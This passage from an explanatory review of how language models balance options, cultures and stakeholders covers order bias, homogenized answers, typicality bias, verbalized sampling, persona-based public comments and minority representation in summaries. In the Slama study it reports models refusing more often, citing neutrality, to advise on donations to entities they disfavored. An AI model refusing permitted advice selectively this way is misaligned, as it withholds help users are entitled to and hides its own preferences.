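Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by subtracting the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two positions. On mathematics, this cut DeBERTa's gap to 8.7 points but Skywork-Llama-8B's only to 19.1, and in a few cases the gap grew slightly.

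They did not examine whether language models pick up these biases from reward models. Their experiment also put the options in the user's question rather than in the reply, so it measured order bias in judging answers. A closer test would have a reward model score replies that list the same policy options in several orders. Until someone does this, reward models are a plausible but undemonstrated source of order bias in generated lists.

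### How similar are open-ended answers?

If a model leaves an option off its list, the order of the list matters little to the people who favor that option. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how much models' answers vary when a request has many good answers. They collected about 26,000 such requests, 15% of which involved brainstorming, from real chatbot conversations. For the main experiment, they took 100 requests and had each of 25 models answer each one 50 times.

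They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The closer two lists are in direction, the higher the similarity score of the texts, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. If this holds for policy options, a user who combines options from several models may gain less variety than expected.

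A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request score higher partly because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though less than the original comparison suggested.

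Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and dozens of others were rarer (some answers offered several metaphors). In data from Jiang and colleagues' own models, the river's share was 90.2%. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so other requests may bring out more ideas.

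This pattern looks like majority bias, but whether it is depends on the standard of balance. To judge it by proportional balance, we would need to know how often people compare time to a river, a very old metaphor. Neither team has a human sample to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small one online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Proportional balance is easier to judge in a public consultation, because the organisers can count how many people hold each view.

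### How a taste for typical text narrows the answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the lost variety to the preferences of the people whose ratings developers use in training. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text "typicality bias".

To test whether people prefer more typical replies, researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of model replies that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They picked 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each reply was by the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, assigned to its words. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The estimated strength of this preference, α, was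 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no preference. Part of this could be a preference for clearer writing, because equally correct replies can still differ in quality.

The effect on training follows from a short derivation. Let π₀(y | x) be the base model's probability of writing reply y to prompt x. Zhang and colleagues split the reward into the reply's true usefulness u, a bonus for typical text, and an error term that depends only on the prompt:

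r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Training looks for new probabilities π that give a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. The objective is

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". To see why, one can rewrite the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the distribution on the right. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals that distribution.

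The next step is to put the split reward into this solution. The bonus becomes exp((α/β) log π₀), which equals π₀ raised to the power α/β. It multiplies the π₀ already there, while the error term cancels because it is the same for every reply to the prompt. That leaves

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ exp(u(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally useful replies, so it drops out. Their new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones raised to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever raters prefer typical text. This shifts probability from less likely replies to more likely ones, and the effect is stronger when the penalty β is small.

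The estimates from HelpSteer don't give a value for γ, because γ also depends on β, which developers choose, and because the researchers measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

Preference ratings are probably not the only cause. Zhang and colleagues tested poem writing in Tulu 3, an open model released at several stages of training. They scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary requests, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and 10.8% after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. So about 70% of the loss came before any training on preferences. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

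### What a power of 2 does to the group of sixty

Suppose a base model writes 67% of its options on cost, 25% on privacy and 8% on access, matching the shares of the group of sixty who hold each value. Suppose also that α equals β, so γ is 2, and that raters find the options equally useful. Squaring the group sizes of 40, 15 and 5 gives 1,600, 225 and 25, which total 1,850. The new shares are about 86%, 12% and 1%.

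If a program drew six options independently, the chance that none concerned access would be (55/60)⁶, or about 59%, with the shares from before training and (1,825/1,850)⁶, or about 92%, with the shares from after it. The share of lists that concerned only cost would rise from 9% to 42%. A user would need 35 draws before training and 221 after it to have a 95% chance of getting at least one option on access.

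Lists drawn at random from the original shares are proportional on average, but most of them still omit the smallest group, the five people who need access. Removing typicality bias would therefore not guarantee them a place, while a rule that reserves one would.

These numbers are only illustrative, since a base model's proportions come from its training text, not from these sixty people. The calculation also assumes that each value has only one possible option. The power in the formula applies to individual replies, so it favours common wordings, which need not belong to the most common value. Suppose cost had ten options with a weight of 4 each, privacy three with a weight of 5 each, and access one with a weight of 5. The shares would start at the same 67%, 25% and 8%, but squaring the weights would change them to about 62%, 29% and 10%. Access would gain slightly because its one option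 is more likely than any single option on cost. Typicality bias therefore leads to majority bias only when the majority's options are also the most predictable.

The options in a real list are also not independent draws, because a model can see the first option when it writes the second and can avoid repeating it. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, by Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, treats separate sampling, writing several candidates in one pass, and adding candidates one at a time as different methods. A list of six in one reply may therefore include access far more often than the calculation implies, or less often if an opening option about cost leads to five variations on it.

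### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Among equally useful replies, a power of 2 has the same effect as halving the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Raising the temperature to counter this would affect every token, including those that keep a sentence coherent, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that higher temperatures add more incoherence than novelty.

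Zhang and colleagues propose changing the request instead. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several responses, typically five, with a probability for each, and tells it to sample from the full range of possible answers. Another version asks only for responses with a probability below some limit, such as 0.10, and lower limits produced more variety.

The researchers argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to whatever kind of request it receives. The most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is one stock joke. A request for five jokes produces a typical list, in which related items appear about equally often. A request for jokes with probabilities should produce a distribution close to the one the base model learned. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states with probabilities, the stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely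 matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

If this is right, asking for a plain list comes closer to equal balance, while verbalized sampling comes closer to a form of proportional balance in which the proportions come from the training text. Neither reflects how many of the sixty people care about access unless the prompt includes that number.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, and larger models gained more than small ones. On the poems by Tulu 3 after DPO, it kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. The basic version did reduce quality somewhat in smaller models. Human raters also judged the variety of pairs of texts on a scale from 1 to 4:

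| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list brought nearly all of the gain, and the probabilities added little. They mattered more for poems and stories.

The test most like listing options used 40 questions, such as "Name a US state", that each had at least 20 correct answers. Verbalized sampling produced more of the correct answers than the other methods did, and almost no wrong ones. In another test, models played people asked to donate to a charity. With verbalized sampling, the amounts they gave came closer to the spread among real participants. This result is useful for proportional balance because it compares the models with people rather than with training text.

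Zhang and colleagues' automatic scores for variety come from the same embedding model that Jiang and colleagues used, and such scores can rise without many new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues later found this when they reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The embedding scores rose considerably, and among answers they could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ones less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Five new descriptions of a cheap service wouldn't help someone who needs an option on access.

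*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many answers. Verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities after the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt, while Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 89.3%. Most of GPT-4o's gap came from putting the instructions in the system prompt, where even a plain request covered only 76.3%. With the instructions in the user's message, also asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised Llama's slightly. These are older models and easy questions, but for a list of options, simply asking for many may bring most of the benefit.

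The stated probabilities may also be unreliable. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites earlier work that found models poorly calibrated with numbers. When a model attaches "0.08" to an option on access, that figure does not come from a count of people. If the organisers know the real numbers, software can use those to allocate the places, and the model can be used only to write the options.

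### What shuffling the finished list can and cannot repair

Software can shuffle the list after the model writes it. For exam questions this solves the problem completely, because the correct answer then lands in each place a quarter of the time, whatever the model's habits. Shuffling also leaves the content unchanged, which Tang and colleagues could not guarantee when they changed the model's internal activity. The program should add the letters after the shuffle, and the model should avoid phrases such as "unlike the first option", which would no longer make sense.

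Shuffling a list of policy options prevents the model's favourite from always coming first. This helps, on average over many readers, if they or a second model choosing from the list favour the top item.

A simple shuffle gives each option, but not each value, an equal chance of coming first. If four options concern cost, one privacy and one access, cost comes first two-thirds of the time. That suits proportional balance. For equal balance, the program could pick one of the three values at random and then one of its options, so that each value comes first a third of the time. This requires someone to have labelled the options by value.

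Shuffling can't add an option that the model never wrote. In the illustration, 92% of lists have nothing on access, and reordering them doesn't change that. Shuffling also doesn't undo the influence of early options on later ones. If the model began with cost and then wrote five variations on it, shuffling hides which option came first but leaves all six in the list. It also doesn't even out the descriptions when one option got a vague sentence and the others got a paragraph each.

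If the list leaves out a value, the user has to ask again, either for a longer list, for options that address the missing value, or for options for each stakeholder separately. An organiser who already knows that five people need access can do this, but one who is using the model to find out which values are at stake may not notice that anything is missing.

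## Choosing between cultures and stakeholders whose values conflict

If a model might leave a group off its list, an organiser can write one option for each group in advance and ask the model only to choose. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 language models this kind of choice among the values of ten cultures.

### Ten answers to every dilemma

For the test, the researchers selected 2,182 open-ended questions about work, family, education and other everyday matters from a larger existing set. They have in mind conflicts such as how a family should share its responsibilities. Some cultures would go by merit, some by age, and others would insist on equality between men and women. Each question came with ten answers, one for each cultural cluster in GLOBE, a study of values and leadership in 62 societies. An OpenAI reasoning model wrote each answer in one sentence, using descriptions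 of the clusters' values that didn't name the clusters. Reviewers then checked that each answer would seem reasonable within its own cluster and differed in meaning from the other nine.

The researchers ordered the answers using a Latin square, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and column. Each row set the order for one question, so over ten questions each cluster's answer appeared once in each position. This cancels out the effect of position across questions, but each model saw each question in only one order, so position could still affect the result on any single question.

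If the models treated the clusters alike, each would win about 10% of the time. The table gives the average shares.

| Cluster | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo (English-speaking countries) | 11.3% |
| Latin Europe, Latin America, Southern Asia and Confucian Asia | 33.2% together |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
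| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

The Nordic answer came first in all 17 models, with shares from 16.1% for Cohere's command-r to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. It also came first in all seven subject areas. Rahman and Salam call the models' outlook Western-centric. That description is only partly accurate, because the answers for sub-Saharan Africa did slightly better than those for the English-speaking countries.

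### How much position mattered

To measure order bias, the researchers took each cluster's wins and counted how many came from each of the ten places. They summarised the result with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (N(k − 1))), where χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here N is the cluster's total number of wins, k is the number of places, Oᵢ is the number of wins from place i, and Eᵢ is the number expected if wins were spread evenly. V is 0 if the wins are spread evenly and 1 if they all come from one place. It ranged from 0.051 for Nordic Europe to 0.088 for Eastern Europe. The researchers treat an effect below 0.10 as negligible.

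With ten places, a V of 0.088 means that a place's share of the wins typically differs from 10% by about 2.6 percentage points. Some places differed by more. The Eastern Europe cluster got 15.5% of its wins from first place and 6.4% from eighth, so its answers were about 2.4 times as likely to win when placed first as when placed eighth. Nine of the ten clusters did disproportionately well in first place. The researchers pooled all 17 models for this measure, so opposite leanings in different models would partly cancel.

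An answer's content still mattered much more than its place in the list. The shares imply that Eastern European answers won about 9% of the time when listed first, which was the best position but still gave them less than an even share. Nordic answers listed first won about 23% of the time.

A balanced design such as a Latin square cancels the effect of position on average, but it can't make a model less sensitive to order, although Rahman and Salam credit it with keeping the effect small. Neither a Latin square nor the other methods for cancelling position can remove the model's remaining preference for certain content. A council that shuffled its ten options perfectly would still get the Nordic one twice as often as it would under an even split.

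### What the models prefer

The experiment can't fully separate a preference for Nordic values from a preference for the sentences that represented them. One model wrote all the answers, and the reviewers checked whether each was reasonable but not whether all ten were equally appealing. If that model wrote better sentences about consensus and equality than about hierarchy, the other models may have responded partly to the writing. To test this, people from each cluster could write the answers, or people in many countries could choose from the same ten. The second test would also measure how many people worldwide would choose the answer labelled Nordic. Proportional balance depends on that number, not on the Nordic countries' share of the world's population, which is far below 10%. All the questions were also in English, which may have favoured some clusters.

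The models' written reasons looked more balanced than their choices. At least two of the nine value dimensions in GLOBE, such as planning for the future or loyalty to one's group, appeared in 87.9% of the reasons. Claude 4 Sonnet mentioned several dimensions most often, in 98.6% of its reasons, but it also favoured the Nordic answer most. Command-r did so less often, in 78.5%, but spread its choices most widely. The number of values in a model's explanation could therefore mislead a reader about how balanced its choices are.

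Rahman and Salam left out specialised reasoning models, and the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found stable content preferences in five frontier models, which they do not name. They asked each model to compare every pair of 72 entities that could receive donations, counterbalancing the order, and to rank 36 of the entities directly. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

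These preferences also carried over into advice. When Slama and colleagues asked in separate queries which of two entities a user should donate to, the models' recommendations closely matched their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their own leanings. The models also refused to advise more often when the choice involved entities they preferred less. Three of them cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of their refusals for the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 1% to 2% for the most-preferred quarter. Such preferences need not be political, unlike chatbots' left-right lean, and a user who asked about one pair of charities could not notice them.

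### Writing comments for seven stakeholders

If a model prefers some groups over others, one response is to have it speak for each group in turn instead of choosing among them. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) tested this on American rulemaking in *DOCKET*. Before issuing a regulation, a federal agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and must respond to the significant ones. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and used 558 proceedings to test whether models could anticipate what people had written.

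Five models received the provisions of each proposed rule and had to list the claims that commenters were likely to make and tie each claim to a provision. In the basic version, one prompt asked for comments from the general public. In the other version, a program ran seven prompts, one for each stakeholder persona: industry, labour unions, advocacy groups, experts, state or local government, law firms and individual citizens. The union prompt, for example, told the model to focus on worker safety, job protection and fair labour standards. The program ran each prompt once, then pooled the seven sets of claims with equal nominal weight.

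Software paired each generated claim with up to three claims from real comments that were closest in meaning. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled the claims in each pair as making the same, related, different or opposing points. With the basic prompt, only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a real one.

Personas helped the models cover more of the real claims. GPT-5's coverage rose from 37.8% to 60.4%, though much of this increase came from producing more claims. Seven runs produced about three times as many, and the proportion that matched a real claim rose by only about two points. But Llama 3.3 70B produced roughly half as many claims with personas as without, and its coverage still rose from 33.3% to 45.6%. For that model, at least, the personas added some points that the single prompt had missed.

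The personas did less to capture the substance of what each group had to say. A union persona's claims, for example, should match those of real unions more often than those of other groups, but Spangher and colleagues found only a slight tendency of this kind across the personas. The personas had more effect on the position the model took. GPT-5 agreed with real union claims 76% of the time when it wrote as a government agency and 51% of the time when it wrote as an individual.

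The comments also left out much of the disagreement about values. With the basic prompt, 4.5% of GPT-5-mini's claims were arguments from fairness or other values, compared with 26.6% of human claims, and 5.1% opposed a provision outright, compared with 30.4%. Most of its claims were procedural, such as complaints that a provision was unclear. A pool of comments can therefore include one attributed to each group and still omit most of what the groups disagree about.

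### Whose side the models took

The researchers also measured which groups the models sided with. They looked only at pairs in which the judge model had found the same point or an opposing one, and calculated

agreement = same / (same + opposing)

The table compares agreement with industry and with unions, both for the basic prompt and for the pooled personas.

| Model | Industry, basic | Unions, basic | Industry, personas | Unions, personas |
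|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 38% | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60% | 48% | 56% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 60% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 26% | 50% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 46% | 45% | 36% |

Five models, each used with two methods, gave ten sets of results. In eight of them, the models agreed less with unions than with any other group, and in a ninth, unions tied for lowest. In all ten, the models agreed less with unions than with industry.

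Other human commenters also often disagree with unions, so this pattern may not be a bias against them. When Spangher and colleagues compared randomly chosen human comments with others on the same rule, the comments agreed 75% of the time overall, 77% with industry and 67% with unions, though the union figure came from only six pairs of claims. In a larger comparison, human claims from other proceedings at the same agency agreed with unions 14% of the time and with each of the other groups 23% to 36% of the time.

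According to the paper's main text, models side against unions even more than other commenters do. According to an appendix, the models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are, and instead side with the median commenter. The appendix's conclusion is better supported, because six pairs can't support the stronger claim. The comparison across proceedings is also imperfect, since it used a different judge model and the claims were about different rules.

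A model that sides with the median commenter can still be biased toward the majority. Even proportional balance gives a minority some of the space, so a model that always took the most common side would give the minority too little. Part of the gap between unions and the other groups comes from subject matter. Three quarters of union claims concerned safety, compared with 14% of other groups' claims, and models tended to disagree with safety claims no matter who made them. Adjusting for this closed about half the gap.

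The models still gave unions' points roughly their share of attention. Averaged over all ten sets of results, each group's share of the real claims that matched a generated one was within a few per cent of what chance would produce. But when a model addressed one of the unions' points, it was more likely to argue against it, which a count of how often each group's topics came up would not have shown.

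The measurement depends on a model's labels. Four other judge models reviewed pairs that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as opposing. They confirmed that label only 18% to 33% of the time and usually called the claims related instead. Two other judges relabelled all the pairs and also found the lowest agreement for unions, so that pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. But these two judges ranked the models differently, and the researchers draw no conclusions about which model agrees with people most.

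### Choosing the weights

Running one persona per stakeholder is a constraint enforced in code, because the program gives every group on its list a turn, even one the model would otherwise leave out. But giving each group one run doesn't give them equal space. Spangher and colleagues left the number of claims up to the model, which usually produced 15 to 30 per proceeding for the law-firm persona and 10 to 20 for the individual persona. If it produced 30 for law firms and 10 for individuals, law firms would have three times the influence on the pooled result.

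The researchers describe three other ways to set the weights. Each fits a different idea of balance:

| Weighting | Effect |
|---|---|
| The same number of claims from each persona | Equal balance among the seven groups |
| Weights that follow each group's share of real commenters | Proportional balance, with about 60% for individuals |
| Weights that follow who commented on each provision | Proportional balance, worked out for each provision |

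They did not report results for these, but released the data so that others could calculate them. Software can apply any of the three exactly, but someone still has to decide whether a union with thousands of members should count as much as one citizen, as much as all citizens together, or somewhere in between.

The choice of which groups to list also affects how much weight each interest gets. In the 558 proceedings, every law-firm comment was on behalf of a client, and 54 of the 60 distinct law-firm comments were for industry. If the law-firm persona represents the same mix of clients, an even split among seven personas gives industry's interests about 27% of the total weight and unions 14%. Spangher and colleagues counted each law firm as the client it represented when they measured agreement, but kept law firms as a separate persona when they generated comments.

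Proportional weights also require a decision about what to count. The researchers merged near-identical comments, so a mass campaign counted once. The largest set in their collection held about 98,000 comments on a review of national monuments. Counting that set once keeps a single template from dominating, but it also gives the 98,000 people who sent the same letter no more weight than one person who wrote a different one. Counting every sender and counting every distinct letter are both easy to program, and they could produce opposite majorities.

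### How far a prompt can move a model's priorities

An organisation may prefer to ask the model for one overall judgement and use the prompt to correct its priorities. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that this approach has limits. The title refers to the range of recommendations a model can produce after its developer has trained it. An organisation that rents the model can use prompts to move within that range but, according to Park, cannot extend it.

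Park describes a model's priorities as a set of weights, one per stakeholder, that add up to one. The model's weights under a neutral prompt are p₀. The imbalance I₀ is the total difference between these weights and equal ones, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative:

I₀ = Σ |p₀ₛ − 1/S|

Here S is the number of stakeholders and s indexes them. For the group of sixty, suppose a model weights each value by the share of people who care about it, giving 0.67 for cost, 0.25 for privacy and 0.08 for access. These weights differ from equal weights of 0.33 by 0.33, 0.08 and 0.25, so I₀ is 0.67.

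The deviation budget κ is the furthest that any prompt can move the weights, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights p and the original ones. Park calls the weights balanced if their total difference from equal weights is at most some tolerance ε. A prompt can achieve this only if

I₀ − √(2κ) ≤ ε

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to show that if a prompt produces weights with a divergence of at most κ from the original ones, the weights change by at most √(2κ) in total. The distance from the original weights to equal weights is at most the distance from the original to the new weights plus the distance from the new weights to equal ones, so an imbalance of at least I₀ − √(2κ) remains.

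If the sixty people would accept an imbalance of 0.2, then √(2κ) must be at least 0.67 − 0.2 = 0.47, so κ must be at least 0.11. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the nearest acceptable weights, about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23, diverge from the original ones by about 0.15. A model with a budget of 0.12 would meet Park's condition but still be unable to reach the target.

The formula measures how far the weights are from equal, so its definition of balance is equal weights. Under proportional balance, the target for the sixty would be 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, and the same model would have no imbalance. The proof also works with these or any other target weights, but the mathematics can't determine which target is right.

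### Testing the limit

Park measured priorities in two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one before and one after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each version ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Park presented each decision 50 times, shuffling the order of the stakeholders. A stakeholder received five points for first place, four for second, and so on down to one for last. Park turned these points into weights and averaged them.

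After the later training, the share of rankings in which the model put shareholders first fell from 69% to 28%, while the share with customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The training changed which group the model favoured but barely reduced the imbalance, which went from 0.316 to 0.300. An organisation that assumed the finished model was neutral would have unknowingly adopted the developer's priorities.

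The scoring method measures how consistently a model ranks the stakeholders, but not how strongly it favours them. A model that gave the same ranking every time would have an imbalance of 0.4, the highest possible with five stakeholders, whether it weighted the first far more heavily than the last or only slightly more. With three stakeholders, the maximum is 0.33, so this method could never produce the 0.67 in the example of the sixty people. That would require measuring the weights another way, such as by counting the options for each value.

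Park also never measured κ for these rankings or tried a prompt that asked for balance. If the tolerance is 0.2, an imbalance of 0.300 requires a budget of at least 0.005, which is tiny. The result is therefore no evidence that this model could not achieve balance.

A second experiment did try to change models' recommendations. It covered 20 business decisions, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is rising but still within legal limits. Park added a sentence or two about shareholders, a crisis or competitors, and checked whether a model that had favoured the cautious option now favoured the commercial one. Llama switched in 67% of cases before the later training and 9% after it, GPT-5-mini in 25%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%. GPT-5-mini never switched in cases about safety or honesty, but did in 78% of those about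 the welfare of third parties.

These results show that the later training made Llama harder to sway, and that commercial models differ. But a model that resists pressure to compromise on safety may still be able to weigh stakeholders equally when asked. The prompts only described a situation and did not tell the model which priorities to use, so the results can't support Park's claim that better prompting won't help. The cautious option was also always labelled B. If it always came second, as in Park's example, a model that favoured the second option regardless of content would have been scored as cautious.

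The budget may not be fixed. Park justifies the assumption by pointing to the penalty that developers use in training to keep a model close to a reference model. That penalty compares the two models' responses to the same prompt. It doesn't limit how much one model's responses can differ between two prompts, and a prompt that states the required ranking outright might change the weights completely. A budget estimated from a few prompts is therefore only a lower limit on what prompting can do.

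An organisation can also avoid the limit, if there is one, by setting the weights in a program instead of asking the model for them. The program can reserve two places each for cost, privacy and access, and ask the model to fill them in separate calls. The model's own priorities then can't change the number of places, but they can still affect how well it argues for each value. Spangher and colleagues' results suggest that a label in the prompt won't be enough to fix that. Showing GPT-5 evidence from earlier public comments raised the share of its claims that matched real ones from 18.1% to 24.7%, a larger gain than personas produced. For the two places on access, the five people who need it could supply the evidence themselves.

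## Summarising a thousand opinions without losing the minority

If the five people who need access write down what they want, a model no longer has to guess their views, but it can still leave those views out when it condenses everyone's comments into a page. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) measures how often this happens. It introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions from the public and people's ratings of the summaries that models wrote from them.

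### Ten questions and 7,500 participants

The researchers asked Americans ten questions, and 300 people answered each one in their own words. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other half were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the person's life.

Five models then summarised batches of these opinions, producing 750 summaries. A separate group of 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question before reading the summary. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their opinion, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

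People can't rate every pairing of an opinion with a summary, since 1,000 opinions and one summary from each of 18 models already make 18,000 pairings. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a small judge model, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the human ratings and tested it on the rest. It reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. It takes about 0.03 seconds per pairing, while most general language models need more than 8, so judging one summary against 1,000 opinions takes half a minute instead of over two hours.

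DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The models' average scores across the four ratings ranged from 0.550 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from ten to about a hundred, then levelled off. Eleven of the 18 models did better on two-sided questions than on open ones, where opinions were more scattered.

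The prompt asked only for "an overall summary of the comments", with percentages instead of head counts. It didn't mention minorities or balance, so the results show what models do by default.

### Two ways to find the minority

A summary can score well on average and still represent one group badly. To check for this, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They compared the minority's average representativeness score with everyone else's, using two definitions of "minority".

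One definition counted participants as the minority if they answered "yes" when asked whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" counted as the majority. The other definition picked out opinions whose meaning was rare among those collected.

The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. This is unsurprising, because one definition depends on how people think their views compare with the country's, and the other on how their answers compare with other participants' answers. A supporter of tariffs may report being in a minority, believing that most of the country disagrees, while 200 other participants give the same answer in similar words. An opponent of tariffs may worry about the price of imported violin strings, which nobody else mentions, and still feel part of a large majority. People can also be wrong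 about what the country thinks. If each definition picked out a tenth of the participants and the two were unrelated, a tenth of each group would also be in the other by chance.

| Group compared with everyone else | Shortfall in representativeness |
|---|---|
| Self-reported minority, tariffs | up to 0.08 |
| Self-reported minority, AI | about 0.02 |
| Opinions rare in meaning, both questions | 0.03 and 0.04 |
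| Random groups of the same size | 0.001 to 0.002 |

Every model represented the self-reported minority less well than the rest on both questions. The random groups served as a control, since any small group will differ slightly from the others by chance. Even the smallest minority gap was at least ten times as large as the gap for the random groups. Across all ten original questions, the researchers found a gap of about 0.036.

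Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the smaller number of people who called themselves a minority on that question, which would make their views easier to overlook. Two questions aren't enough to test this, because the tariff question also differed in having two sides. A summary of a two-sided dispute can get a high average by fitting most people's views well, even if it fits the minority's badly.

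### How much does a gap of 0.08 matter?

The scale makes the gaps look smaller than they are. To train the judge on ratings and comparisons together, the researchers placed both on a range from −1 to 7 and converted it:

score = (label + 1)/8

The ordinary ratings from 1 to 5 fill only the middle of this range, from 0.25 to 0.75, so one rating point equals 0.125. The largest tariff gap is about two-thirds of a point, the gaps for rare opinions are a quarter to a third of a point, and the AI gap is about a sixth. A full point is the difference between an opinion that is "fully represented" and one that is "mostly represented", with some minor nuance missing.

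The best and worst of the 18 models differed by between 0.05 and 0.1 on representativeness. Being in the minority on tariffs could therefore reduce how well a summary represents a person by about as much as having the worst model write it instead of the best.

An average also doesn't show how the loss is spread. A gap of 0.08 could mean that every minority opinion loses a little detail. It could also mean that 84% of the minority do as well as everyone else and 16% drop from the top rating to the bottom one, since 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. A council could probably accept the first, but in the second, one minority participant in six would have gained nothing by writing in. On the AI question, the same calculation gives one in 25. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to publish the whole distribution of scores, or at least the lowest ones.

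### Which standard does the gap violate?

DeliberationJudge predicts how well a summary captures one person's opinion, not how much of the summary each group received. Under proportional balance, a small group should get less space than a large one, so a lower score for its members doesn't by itself prove majority bias.

Earlier research on fair summaries mostly measured how much space each group received. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) applies equal and proportional balance to the number of pieces of text from each group. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) also includes a looser version of the proportional rule, modelled on American tests for bias in hiring, and does not recommend a single standard for every use.

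Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that counting space rewards repetition. Suppose two-thirds of a product's reviews are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the negative third spread over four. A proportional summary may have to repeat a positive point to fill its quota. They propose a measure called Equal Coverage, which asks whether a comment has the same chance of matching a sentence in the summary whichever group it came from:

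EC = (1/K) Σ |p − pₖ|

K is the number of groups, pₖ is the chance that a random comment from group k supports a random sentence of the summary, and p is the same chance for a random comment from the full set. A score of zero means the summary covers every group equally well.

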